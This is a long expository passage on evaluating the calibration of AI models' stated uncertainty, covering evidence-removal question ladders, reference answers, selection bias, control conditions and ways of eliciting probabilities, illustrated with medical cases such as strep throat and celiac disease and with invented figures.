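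Multicalibration was motivated by fairness. A bank could predict the same low probability of repayment for everyone in a poor community, based on the community's average. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would hurt the members who were likely to repay. They would not satisfy multicalibration if its collection of groups included one defined by those members' characteristics.

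They also show that the standard is achievable. Their algorithm can make existing predictions multicalibrated without reducing their accuracy. But the groups have to be reasonably large. Calibration for every possible group would require perfect predictions, which no one can learn to make from a limited sample.

On a ladder, the collection should include each rung, each important group of patients and each combination of the two. Five rungs, four patient groups and ten levels of stated probability would make 200 cells, so 2,000 answers would average only ten per cell. A tester therefore has to choose in advance a few groups that have a medical reason to differ, such as children and adults.

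Even the strictest calibration checks don't fully determine the probability for a single patient. Dawid describes a result that if two forecasters use the same information and pass every calibration check it allows, their forecasts must become almost identical over a long series. If one kept giving 40% to patients to whom the other gave 20%, counting how many of those patients were ill would show that at least one was wrong. But either forecaster could change the probability for one patient, or for any finite number of patients, and still pass in the long run.

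### Four sources of a reference answer

A tester needs something to compare the system's answers with. Clinicians or expert panels can give estimates, but these can be wrong in their own ways. Four other sources are available.

| Source | What it tests | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Event probability or confidence, over many patients | The patients are real | Each patient provides only a yes or a no |
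| Simulated patients | Event probability | Gives an exact answer for any evidence state | The answer is exact only for the simulation |
| Published prevalence and test accuracy | Event probability | Gives a realistic figure for a single rung | Rates vary by setting, and many symptom combinations have no published figure |
| The system's own success rate | Confidence | Allows for what the system can do with the evidence | Requires a known correct answer |

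*Recorded outcomes* come from medical records or exam questions. They require no theory of the disease, but the reference class depends on how the cases were collected. The women in the ovarian tumour study had all had surgery, so the 37% cancer rate does not apply to every woman with an ovarian tumour. One dataset used by Li and colleagues contains emergency admissions for only four abdominal diseases, and the model has to choose among them. If it knows nothing else about a patient, the right probabilities are the shares of the four diseases in that dataset, which would be far too high for people with stomach ache in general. Examiners like unusual diseases and include more of them in exam questions, so a system that applied real-world rates to those questions would look badly calibrated.

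*Simulated patients* come from a model whose probabilities the tester knows. The model can be a small *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In an invented example, 10% of patients have strep. Fever occurs in 60% of patients with strep and 30% of those without, and white patches occur in 50% of patients with strep and 10% of those without. Within each group, the two signs are independent. Of 1,000 patients, 60 have strep and a fever, and 270 have a fever without strep, so the probability of strep given a fever is 60 out of 330, or 18%. Among these 330 patients, 30 with strep and 27 without also have white patches, so the probability given both signs is 53%. The tester now has exact answers for three rungs, 53% with both signs, 18% with fever alone and 10% with no facts.

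DDXPlus (2022) is a public dataset of about 1.3 million simulated patients. Each record contains the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history, the disease that the simulation assigned, and a list of possible diseases with probabilities. Those probabilities apply to the complete record, so a tester who removes some of the facts needs new ones. The tester can estimate them by counting how often each disease occurs among all the simulated patients who share the remaining facts.

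The tester must also decide whether to show the system the simulation's probabilities. If the system sees them, the test mostly measures arithmetic. If it doesn't, its answer may differ because its medical knowledge is more accurate than the simulation. For instance, fever and white patches may tend to occur together in real patients, which would make the 53% too high.

*Published prevalence and test accuracy* give a real-world figure. The tester starts with the published rate in the relevant group and updates it using the test's sensitivity and specificity. Cai and colleagues used a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% to update a probability of 5% to 42% after a positive result. This method works well on rungs with few facts, especially the bottom rung, where the answer is the base rate.

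The calculation is only as accurate as the published figures it uses. The Scandinavian evaluation of rapid strep tests found a specificity of 86% for one brand and 98% for another. If the untested woman has a 40% chance of strep and both brands have a sensitivity of 80% (both figures invented), a positive result means a 79% chance of strep with the first brand and 96% with the second. A question that does not name the brand therefore has no single right answer. Published reference answers can also be inconsistent. For two of the other symptom combinations in the influenza cases, Cai and colleagues list the same pre-test probability at a community rate of 10% as at 30%. The two figures cannot both be right unless the symptoms mean something different in flu season.

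Li and colleagues estimate a system's success rate from its repeated answers to the same question. That rate is a standard for judging the system's confidence in its answers. Simulations and published rates are standards for judging the probability it gives for an event.

Even if the tester repeats the question many times, the success rate for one patient can be a poor standard for the system's confidence. Suppose a patient who has strep types only "My throat hurts", and the system answers "no" ten times out of ten. Its success rate is zero, yet an ideal reasoner would also have answered "no", with 90% confidence. Repetition averages out the variation in the system's answers, but they all concern the same patient. The success rate becomes a fair standard when the tester averages it over many patients with similar evidence.

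### Why the final diagnosis is a poor standard for a low rung

Testers often build an evidence-removal ladder from a case with a known diagnosis. Judging the system by how much probability it gave to that diagnosis is reasonable at the top of the ladder, where the evidence is nearly conclusive. Near the bottom, this can penalise a system for giving the probability that the remaining evidence supports.

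Li and colleagues mention a patient who has been tired for two months. She seems to be short of iron, but further blood tests may reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune condition that reduces iron absorption. Suppose 5% of patients with her complaint have celiac disease (an invented figure). Before the blood tests, one system gives celiac disease a probability of 5% and another gives it 60%. The tests then show she has it. The system that gave 60% looks much better when judged by the final diagnosis, with a squared error of 0.16 against 0.90.

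Across all patients with her complaint, however, the system that always gives 5% does better. Its average squared error is about 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the system that always gives 60%. The second system would wrongly identify 19 people as probably having celiac disease for every person it identified correctly.

If the tester picked the patient at random, her diagnosis is some evidence in favour of the system that gave 60%, because that system gave the outcome 12 times the probability that the other system did. But each patient without celiac disease is evidence for the other system by a factor of about 2.4, so three of them are enough to outweigh her diagnosis.

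If the tester chose the case because it ended in celiac disease, the outcome is not evidence of which system had the better probabilities, because the patient was certain to have the disease either way. Adding hundreds of cases chosen the same way would make the result worse, because the system that exaggerates the rare disease would score better every time. Textbook cases and published case reports carry this risk, since authors often write them up because the diagnosis was surprising.

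The tester can fix this by choosing patients according to what is known on the bottom rung. That means including everyone who came in with two months of tiredness, whatever the eventual diagnosis, and building a ladder for each. Without such records, the tester can use a published rate or a simulation as the reference answer for the lower rungs and the final diagnosis for the top. By that standard, the system that gave celiac disease a 5% probability was right about the tired patient, provided it raised that figure when the blood test results arrived.

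## How is a ladder of questions built?

Once a tester has a source of reference answers, they need to write questions that differ only in the ways they intend. This is easiest with an evidence-removal ladder, because the case and the question stay the same.

### Removing evidence from one case

The tester first chooses a target, which should be a claim that is clearly true or false at a stated time. For a patient who has been tired for two months, the target could be whether she has celiac disease on the day she sees her doctor. "What is wrong with her?" is harder to grade because she may have several conditions. The tester also needs a reference answer for every rung. Here, the answers come from a simulation of 100,000 tired patients, 5,000 of whom have celiac disease. All the figures for this patient are invented.

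Next, the tester lists every fact in the case that bears on the target, including facts that count against it. Experts can rank these facts. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians ranked the clues in 40 reports of rare diseases. The team then made five versions of each report: the original, one without the name of the disease, one that also lacked the strongest clue, one without the two strongest clues, and one with details such as the patient's age and the timing of the illness removed or blurred.

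The tester then divides the facts into units, each of which is kept or removed as a whole. The usual units in a medical record are the history, the examination, imaging and laboratory tests. Units can also be smaller, as in the tired patient's case, which has four: her bowel symptoms, her iron level, an antibody test and a biopsy.

A unit has to include every trace of its fact. If the history mentions that the patient stopped eating gluten when her results came back, deleting the antibody result does not remove the information. Written conclusions cause the same problem. In Li and colleagues' example, a case of Hirschsprung disease, the biopsy section includes the phrase "consistent with Hirschsprung's disease". The model gave the right diagnosis every time it saw that section, but it could have copied the diagnosis from that phrase.

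Four units that can each be present or absent give 16 evidence states. A ladder that removes one unit at a time uses five of them. Removing the latest test first is realistic, because the doctor was in each of those states at some point. Removing the strongest clue first usually makes the answer change sooner, but it can produce states that rarely occur, such as a patient who has had a biopsy but no blood test.

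Every rung should have the same wording apart from the removed facts. In this ladder, each rung opens with "A 29-year-old woman sees her family doctor because she has been tired for two months" and closes with "What is the probability that she has celiac disease?"

| Text in between | Matching patients with celiac disease | Matching patients without it | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She also has bloating and loose stools. Her iron is low. A blood test for transglutaminase antibodies is positive. A biopsy of her small intestine shows flattened villi." | 1,215 | 1 | 99.9% |
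| "She also has bloating and loose stools. Her iron is low. A blood test for transglutaminase antibodies is positive." | 1,350 | 57 | 96% |
| "She also has bloating and loose stools. Her iron is low." | 1,500 | 1,900 | 44% |
| "She also has bloating and loose stools." | 3,000 | 19,000 | 14% |
| (Nothing) | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

The counts assume that the bowel symptoms occur in 60% of patients with celiac disease and 20% of those without it. The rates are 50% and 10% for low iron, 90% and 3% for a positive antibody test, and 90% and 2% for flattened villi, the tiny projections that absorb food. The counts also assume that the findings are independent within each group.

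One ladder like this is not enough, because every clue in it points towards celiac disease. A system that simply believed every clue would do well. The tester should add a twin ladder in which the antibody test is negative, which gives a probability of about 8% (150 patients with the disease and 1,843 without it). The rung below the test is then the same for both women. Of the patients who reach it, 41% test positive and 59% test negative, and

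0.41 × 96% + 0.59 × 8% = 44%,

as the averaging rule requires.

The question itself is also a hint, since people rarely ask about celiac disease without a reason. Asking about thyroid disease and depression as well, in separate conversations, shows whether the system raises its estimate for any disease it is asked about.

Finally, the tester checks that the rungs differ as intended. Doctors who have not seen the full case each read one rung and give a probability. If they are as sure without the antibody result as with it, another sentence probably reveals the result. In a pilot run, a model answers each rung several times, and the tester looks for steps where its success rate does not change. The versions made by Ajmal M. and colleagues differed greatly by this standard, with the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, falling from 95% to 32.5% as information was removed.

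A model sometimes does better after the tester removes a fact. Ajmal M. and colleagues count such cases as a sign of unstable reasoning. The tester should rewrite the ladder only if the experts agree that the fact was misleading, because discarding every ladder on which a model behaves oddly would remove the errors the test is supposed to find.

### From a river to one house

The easiest way to build a general-to-individual ladder is to choose the question about the individual first and work upwards. The tester identifies the population rate someone would need to answer that question, then adds a settled fact about the same subject at the top. Each rung needs its own reference answer because the questions are about different things.

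The example below is about flooding. The length of the River Severn, in Britain, is real, and the other figures are invented.

| Question | Reference answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the River Severn? | About 354 km | A reference work |
| In a typical year, what share of the homes on the Severn's flood plain does river water enter? | About 1% | Flood records |
| A house stands on the Severn's flood plain, 30 metres from the river, and has no flood defences. River water has entered it in 6 of the past 60 years. Will river water enter it in 2027? | 10% | The history of the house |
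| A house stands on the Severn's flood plain. Will river water enter it in 2027? | 1% | The rate for the flood plain |
| Will my house flood in 2027? | About 0.2% | The rate for all homes in the country |

The two questions about a house on the flood plain are worded identically except for the removed facts, so they form a short evidence-removal ladder inside the longer one. They also define a flood as river water entering the house, so water in the garden alone clearly doesn't count. The last question is vague because real questions are, so the tester should accept a range of answers.

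The tired patient's ladder has a biopsy at the top that nearly settles the question, but the house's ladder has no equivalent. Even someone who knows everything about the house's position and history can only give a probability of 10%, because the weather of 2027 has not happened yet. This ladder therefore tests whether a system stays uncertain when it has many relevant facts but none that can settle the question.

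Experts should check the population rate especially carefully, because two answers lower on the ladder depend on it or a similar one. In the pilot run, the tester should confirm that the system knows the general facts. Otherwise, it might answer poorly about the house only because it doesn't know enough about rivers.

### Quiz clues that get easier

Quiz writers have made something like question ladders for years. In quizbowl, a team trivia contest, a moderator reads out a series of clues to one answer, starting with the most obscure, and players interrupt as soon as they think they know it. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this format to test language models. One of its questions, whose answer is ice, starts with the names of some drilling tools, moves on to the study of past atmospheric gases, and ends by asking for the material found in glaciers.

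Six writers and ten editors produced 243 questions with 1,236 sentences of clues. As they wrote, an interface showed them what GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, would answer after each sentence and how confident it was. They were told to keep the model wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, while making sure most people could answer by the end. Sung and colleagues then checked that the questions got easier with more clues. GPT-4, a stronger model, was right about 7% of the time after a fifth of the clues and 52% of the time after all of them. Fifteen experienced players, who guessed after every clue, also improved steadily.

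Each clue is meant to fit only one answer, so someone who knew everything would be certain after the first. Uncertainty on the lower rungs comes from gaps in what the player or model knows. The tired patient is different, because a doctor who knows everything about celiac disease still cannot diagnose it from tiredness alone. A system could be good at recognising the limits of its own knowledge and still fail to notice that a question leaves out something important.

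The writing instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers from GPT-3.5, so models that make similar mistakes will look more overconfident on these questions than on ordinary ones. For the same reason, the pilot model for any ladder should not be one of the models being tested.

Questions like these also go out of date. Sung and colleagues found that GPT-4 could answer 80% of the questions in TrickMe, a similar set from 2019, after seeing 60% of the clues. When a model knows the answer that early, the later clues test little. *GRACE* was written against models that are now old, so anyone using it today should repeat the pilot run with a current model.

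### Hints for a secret item

Zhang and colleagues had language models write the clues for their guessing games. They used hints rather than having two models play twenty questions, because the early questions might be irrelevant or misleading, which would make a poor ladder. In the *Hinter–Guesser method*, one model (the Hinter) is given the secret item and adds a helpful but not too obvious hint at each turn. Another model (the Guesser) gives its best guess and reports whether other answers still fit. The game ends when the Guesser is right and reports that no other answer fits. This produced ladders for 226 objects and 223 cities, averaging about eight hints per object and seven per city. The researchers then gave every model they tested the same hints.

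The Guesser's report on other candidates helps separate knowledge from luck. In the ladder for Bogor, in Indonesia, the first four hints are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. Kuala Lumpur and Chiang Mai also fit, so a model that names Bogor at this point has guessed correctly but should not be confident.

This safeguard depends on the Guesser's knowledge of cities. If the Guesser misses another city that fits the hints, the ladder stops too early. A tested model that accounts for the missed city will be rightly unsure on the top rung but will look underconfident. The tester can reduce this risk by asking a different model or a person with an atlas to look for other cities that fit the final set of hints.

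### Parts of a clinical record

Medical records and exam cases already come in sections, which makes them convenient for building ladders. Li and colleagues divided 200 emergency admissions and 209 exam-style cases into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. They showed the history in every evidence state and added different combinations of the other sections. They left out the emergency patients' bacterial cultures because those results come back after the doctor has to decide.

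Other researchers divide the record differently. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an experiment that hid one of six categories at a time: symptoms, social history, past illnesses, examination, laboratory tests or imaging. This shows how much each category contributes when all the others are present, but every version still has five categories, so the experiment does not test how a model behaves when it knows almost nothing.

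Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, cut each case by length instead. They showed the model 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it, where 1% meant one sentence of a report or one exchange between doctor and patient. A program can do this to any case without a clinician. But a fifth of the text rarely contains a fifth of the useful information. If the decisive result comes early, the rungs above it hardly differ, and if it comes at the end, only the full case includes it.

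A tester can also hold back certain results. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) describes staged conversations based on published case reports. The model gets the history, examination findings and routine laboratory results before the medical images. Pathology, genetic and other results that could give away the diagnosis come only at the final stage, because a model that had them earlier could name the disease without having learned anything from the images.

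### Linked paragraphs

Li and colleagues took their linked-paragraph questions from MuSiQue, a collection based on Wikipedia. One question asks when the people who first imported slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. One paragraph establishes that the films were made in New Zealand, another that the Dutch brought the first enslaved people to New York, and a third that the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman sighted New Zealand on 13 December 1642.

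The researchers replaced some of these paragraphs with *distractors*, which are paragraphs on related subjects that do not help to answer the question. This gave eight evidence states:

- the question with no paragraphs
- three distractors
- the paragraph about the films, with two distractors
- the paragraph about New York, with two distractors
- each of the three possible pairs of useful paragraphs, with one distractor
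- all three useful paragraphs

The tester knows which step each paragraph supplies, so they can easily see which fact is missing. Medical evidence is less clear-cut because it can make a diagnosis more likely without being a necessary step towards it, as low iron does for celiac disease. A tester who used only questions in which each paragraph supplies a necessary step would therefore learn little about how a system handles merely suggestive evidence.

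### What filtering leaves out

Zhang and colleagues kept only the games that the Guesser eventually solved. Ren and colleagues kept only dialogues with more than ten turns and reports with more than ten sentences, so that each case contained enough information. Such filters are reasonable for a ladder that needs a well-supported answer at the top, but they make the set of cases unrepresentative.

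In medicine, the filter removes patients who never get a clear diagnosis. Suppose doctors find a cause for 70 of 100 tired patients. If the tester keeps only those 70, a system that is always certain doctors will find a cause would be right every time. Over all 100 patients, it would be right 70% of the time.

Filtering can distort the lower rungs too. Cities that a Guesser can identify are probably more famous than average, so a system that always guesses famous cities will do better on the filtered games than on unfiltered ones. A filter on length also removes people who have little to tell the doctor, even though the bottom rung is supposed to represent their questions.

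Some tests deliberately include questions with no good answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) uses clinical multiple-choice questions in which information is missing or no option is correct. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) presents psychiatric cases in stages, some of which come before there is enough evidence for a diagnosis. A tester who filters for solvable cases can similarly keep the rejected ones as a separate set and check that the system stays uncertain on every rung.

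### Controls

A system's answers may change between two rungs for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. The table lists the main controls for this, using the tired patient as the example.

| Control | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo fact | Add "Her appointment was at 10:15" to the rung with bowel symptoms. The answer should stay at 14%. | The system becomes more confident because the prompt is longer. |
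| Same number of facts, different content | Give her bowel symptoms with either low iron (44%) or a positive antibody test (83%). | The system counts facts and ignores how much each one matters. |
| Constant length | Replace each removed fact with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. | The system reacts to the length of the prompt. |
| Shuffled order | Put the facts in random order, and keep that order on every rung. | The system reacts to where a fact appears. |
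| No labels | Leave out phrases such as "question 4 of 5" or "limited information". | The system becomes cautious because the prompt suggests it. |
| Separate sessions | Start a new conversation for every rung. | The system sticks to an earlier answer or remembers a removed fact. |
| Fresh or altered cases | Use a new patient, or reverse the antibody result. | The system recalls a published case. |

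Placebo facts are hard to write because a fact meant to be uninformative can still carry information. Zhang and colleagues list 30 for the city game, such as the fact that the city contains buildings, and 26 for the object game, such as the fact that the object has at least one property. A few of these are informative. For example, learning that an object could in theory be observed rules out some abstract answers. The risk is greater in medical questions, because even a person's job can affect the probability of a disease. The tester should ask experts whether the added fact would change their estimate.

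It is also best to average the results over several placebo facts. People usually have a reason for mentioning the time of an appointment, so a system might reasonably treat it as relevant. If the answer moves in the same direction after many different placebos, the length of the prompt is a more likely cause.

A placebo test needs three versions of the question: one without the extra fact, one with a useful fact and one with the placebo. The version with the useful fact tests whether the system responds to evidence. Without it, a system that gives every patient the same probability would pass.

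Li and colleagues used several controls in their linked-paragraph questions. They kept the number of paragraphs constant in nearly every version. They also shuffled the useful paragraphs and distractors once for each question and kept that order, so that a paragraph's position did not reveal what was missing. They never told the model which evidence state it was in.

Padding questions to keep their length constant can distract a model from the evidence. Ajmal M. and colleagues found that a specialist medical model often failed to apply its knowledge when the case description was wordy. If a system does badly on a padded rung, the padding may be part of the reason. Padded questions are also unrealistic, since people with little to report tend to write short messages. A careful tester runs both versions, the padded one to find out what the system is responding to and the short one to see how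 it would behave in ordinary use.

Leaving out labels is not enough if the system can see several rungs at once. Given all five versions of the tired patient's case in one prompt, a system can easily tell that they run from more information to less, and it could give five falling numbers without properly judging any version.

Separate sessions prevent this. In a continuing conversation, the tester can only start at the bottom of the ladder and add facts, as Oskamp did with his judges. That is closer to how people use chatbots, so it is worth testing too, but the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared clues laid out as a dialogue with a short summary of the same clues in one message. Accuracy changed little, but in the object game, the average probability one small model gave that the clues were sufficient to establish its answer fell from 63%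 to 13%. A tester who mixed the two formats in one ladder could mistake such a change for an effect of missing information.

Memorised cases are a problem because medical ladders are usually built from exam questions and published case reports, which may be in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the tired woman's case report may still use her biopsy result after the tester has removed it. Its answer on the lower rungs would then seem overconfident, or remarkably perceptive if it was right.

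Asking the question with as little information as possible is a useful check for memorisation. If a model repeatedly names a rare disease for a patient who is only described as tired, it has probably seen the case before. Li and colleagues' version with no paragraphs can serve the same purpose, although a correct answer may come from general knowledge or luck. A wrong answer does not rule out memorisation, because the model may recognise the case only when it sees more of it.

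Changing the facts is a stronger test. If the tester makes the antibody result negative, the probability of celiac disease should fall from 96% to about 8%. A model that stays near 96% is either recalling the original case or ignoring the antibody result, and trying the same change on a newly written patient can show which. Changing only the patient's name and age would not help much, because the model might still recognise the rest of the case. The altered case also has to make medical sense, so if the biopsy is still in the text, the tester may have to change it too.

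Fresh cases avoid most of these difficulties. They can come from simulations, unpublished records, or patients seen after the model's training ended. Questions about the future are even safer, because no training data can contain the floods of 2027, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes. One wet winter can also flood hundreds of houses on the same river, so it is better to include houses on many rivers and follow them for several years.

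## In what form should the system report its uncertainty?

The wording of the request determines whether a tester measures confidence, event probability or something else. A stated percentage is the best default for most ladders, because any system that writes text can give one and the tester can compare it with a reference answer. Other forms suit particular rungs or serve as a check.

The table shows seven ways to ask, mostly about the untested woman with the sore throat.

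| Form | Sample prompt | What it measures | Needs the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that she has strep throat?" | Event probability | No |
| Probabilities over a list | "Divide 100% between strep throat, a virus and something else as the main cause." | Event probability of each cause | No |
| Range | "Give a range that you are 90% sure contains the share of adults with a sore throat who have strep." | Uncertainty about a population rate | No |
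| Probability of "true" | "Proposed answer: she does not have strep. A: true. B: false. Reply with one letter." | Confidence | Yes |
| Probability of "sufficient" | "Do these facts establish that she does not have strep? A: yes. B: no. Reply with one letter." | Whether the facts are enough, which researchers define in two ways | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | "Does she have strep throat?", asked 20 times in separate conversations | How consistently the system gives one answer | No |
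| Ordinary words | "How likely is strep? Choose from: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance." | Event probability, roughly | No |

### Percentages, lists and ranges

For a question with an open answer, such as the name of the bacterium, the tester asks for the answer and the probability that it is correct. Small changes in how the tester asks can affect calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 science exam questions and measured its calibration error, a score for the gap between confidence and success rate. The error was 0.234 when the model gave its answer and probability together, and 0.340 when it gave the probability in a second message.

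A list shows how the system divides its doubt among possible causes. It needs an entry for "something else", because otherwise the system has to divide 100% among the named diseases, which inflates every figure. The prompt should also ask for the main cause, since a patient can have two infections at once. Even then, the figures may not add up to 100%. When this happened with multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues divided each figure by the total, which would turn 60%, 50% and 10% into 50%, 42% and 8%. This is a sensible way to correct rounding errors, but a total of 120% is a mistake worth recording.

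A fixed list of options also gives the system hints about whether its answer is right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that some models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they chose the closest option and reported 85%. A tester can avoid this by having the system write its own list. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses with a probability for each, its calibration error on the science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. They compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

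When a system estimates a population rate, it needs to give a range. An estimate of "10%" doesn't show whether the system is sure that the figure is between 9% and 11% or has little idea. If it gives 90% ranges for many different rates, about 90% of them should contain the true figure. The life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues used instead fix the width of the range and ask for the probability that it contains the true figure. This stops a system from giving very wide ranges just to be right.

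### Probabilities inside the model

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To use these probabilities to measure confidence, the tester first collects an answer, then shows it to the model as a proposed answer and makes the model choose between "A" for true and "B" for false. The probability of "A", which researchers call *P(True)*, can serve as the model's confidence in the answer.

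Li and colleagues used a similar method before the model had given any answer. Their prompt offered "A" for answering now and "S" for seeking more information, and they calculated confidence from the probabilities of those two tokens alone. If "A" has a probability of 60% and "S" has 20%, confidence is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. They prefer this to a stated percentage because a model that writes "80%" gives two probabilities, the 80% itself and the probability it assigned to writing "80%", and it is unclear which to trust.

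Token probabilities also avoid rounding, which can hide small changes between rungs. In the life-expectancy test, the chat models (those not marketed as reasoning models) gave round numbers about 91% of the time.

The main drawback is that many commercial services do not provide these probabilities, although anyone can read them from a model they run themselves. Tian and colleagues instead asked the true-or-false question ten times and counted how often the model answered "true". A one-letter reply also leaves no room for reasoning, so it may not reflect what the model would conclude after working through the case. Token probabilities may also be poorly calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, generally worsened their calibration in Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

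### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, testers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how many answers match. "Group A strep" and "*Streptococcus pyogenes*" have to count as the same answer, so testers often use another model to check whether two answers mean the same thing.

Agreement, unlike the success rate, does not depend on which answer is correct, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated the same wrong answer all three times for four of them. Claude did so for two of its eight errors.

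Agreement among repeated answers can be a misleading measure of confidence even when the system reasons perfectly. A system that gives the untested woman a 40% chance of strep should answer "no" every time, so its agreement is 100% even though its confidence in "no" should be 60%. Agreement is more useful for open questions such as "Which city is it?", where a system with little information may give many different answers.

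### Ordinary words

A chatbot is likely to express uncertainty with words like "probably" unless someone asks for a number, and people are used to hearing such words from doctors. Testing a system on these words is therefore realistic, but the tester has to decide what probability each one stands for. Tian and colleagues tried two methods. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they attached to each phrase. The other used the model's own record, so if its "likely" answers were right 70% of the time, "likely" meant 70%.

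For GPT-3.5 on the science questions, the calibration error fell from 0.166 with the survey meanings to 0.064 with the model's own. The model used the words fairly consistently, but not in the sense that people would give them. A test of what users would understand should therefore use the survey meanings.

Yoon and colleagues avoided the conversion by attaching a probability range to each phrase, in ten steps from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). Ten steps are too few for some ladders. The biopsy raises the tired patient's probability of celiac disease from 96% to 99.9%, but both figures count as "almost certain".

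Some hedges don't indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. "It is difficult to be certain without an examination" is true whether the probability is 5% or 95%, so the tester should treat it like a refusal.

### When is the information sufficient?

Researchers disagree about when a system has enough information. Zhang and colleagues consider information sufficient when only one answer fits the facts. By this standard, a model that names Bogor while other cities still fit the hints should report that the information is insufficient and give its answer low confidence, even if Bogor is correct.

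Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this idea exactly in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*. The part of a record that the system can see is sufficient for a question if every complete record consistent with that part leads to the same answer. The same part can therefore be sufficient for one question and insufficient for another. For example, a log shows that someone set a device to channel A at time 10, and later entries may be missing. The log is sufficient to determine that the first channel was A, but not which channel the device is on at time 20, because a missing entry could record a later change.

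Li and colleagues instead define sufficiency by how often the model answers correctly. Sufficiency then depends on the model's training as well as the prompt, so the same facts may be sufficient for one model but not another.

The experiment by Xue and colleagues shows how much the two definitions can differ. For 203 cases, they constructed a second valid log that looked identical to the model but had a different answer, which proved that the visible log did not settle the question. Qwen3-32B, an open model, still gave the full log's answer in 87 of these cases (43%). The model should have reported insufficient information in all 203 cases under the single-answer definition, whereas an average confidence of 43% would have been right under the success-rate definition.

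The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. If a biopsy settles the diagnosis but the model cannot interpret it, the facts support only one answer, yet the model's success rate may be zero.

For medical ladders, the success-rate definition is more useful. Even after a positive rapid test, the woman has a 16% chance of not having strep, so under the single-answer definition the information is insufficient with or without the test, and an 84% chance of strep is treated the same as a 40% chance. Xue and colleagues accept that a probable guess may be preferable to no answer in some applications.

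The success-rate definition can reward luck on a single case. If five cities fit the hints and a model always guesses Bogor, its success rate is 100% on the Bogor ladder but 20% across the ladders for all five cities. The hints justify 20% confidence, so averaging over many cases solves the problem.

The prompt has to match the definition. Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether the hints established a single answer, but compared the resulting probabilities with how often the model was right. A model that answered their question perfectly would look underconfident whenever it guessed the right city before the hints ruled out the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2025) uses a prompt about whether a text contains enough information to answer a question, without specifying how certain the model must be. "Enough to rule out every other answer" and "enough for you to be right at least 90% of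 the time" are both clearer.

### How good are stated percentages?

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state the probability that their answers were correct. These stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities of producing those answers, often with half the calibration error. The companies generally did not supply token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the underlying probabilities from agreement among ten repeated answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

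Those models are now obsolete, and the finding about reasoning no longer holds in general. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same underlying models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Greater knowledge does not fully explain this, because on one set of factual questions the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

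The improvement seems to come from exploring alternatives and going back to check them. Removing these steps from the reasoning made calibration worse, while telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also improved when given examples of this kind of reasoning to follow.

Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning, so it provides the best-controlled comparison of the two. But its published scores with reasoning are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on all six sets of questions, possibly because of a copying error.

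Michael and colleagues also found an advantage for reasoning models on their life-expectancy questions. The reasoning models' average confidence was within one percentage point of their success rate, while the six chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%. The chat models also adjusted their confidence less to difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of difficulty, as it would for a system that reports the same confidence on every question. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, though. Some of the chat models are smaller and older, and the prompts asked every model to work step by step.

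The 11 models were still overconfident overall, reporting 88% confidence on average across all their tests but answering correctly 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. On a ladder, that pattern would make a system look overconfident near the bottom and underconfident near the top.

Newer models may be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, a right answer had a 96% chance of receiving a higher stated percentage than a wrong one for DeepSeek Flash, and a 94% chance for Claude Sonnet 5. When confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers instead, the figures were 77% and 79%. All these figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

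The same test shows how sensitive the numbers are to wording. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in different ways, for example by requesting the probability that it was wrong. Depending on the model and wording, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A tester should therefore repeat the whole ladder with another wording to check whether the result holds.

Testers also need to mark answers carefully, because marking a correct answer wrong makes the system look overconfident. Automatic marking gave DeepSeek a success rate of 86%, which rose to 91% after the researchers checked its apparent errors by hand, corrected the marking and dropped one disputed question.

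### Letting the system decline

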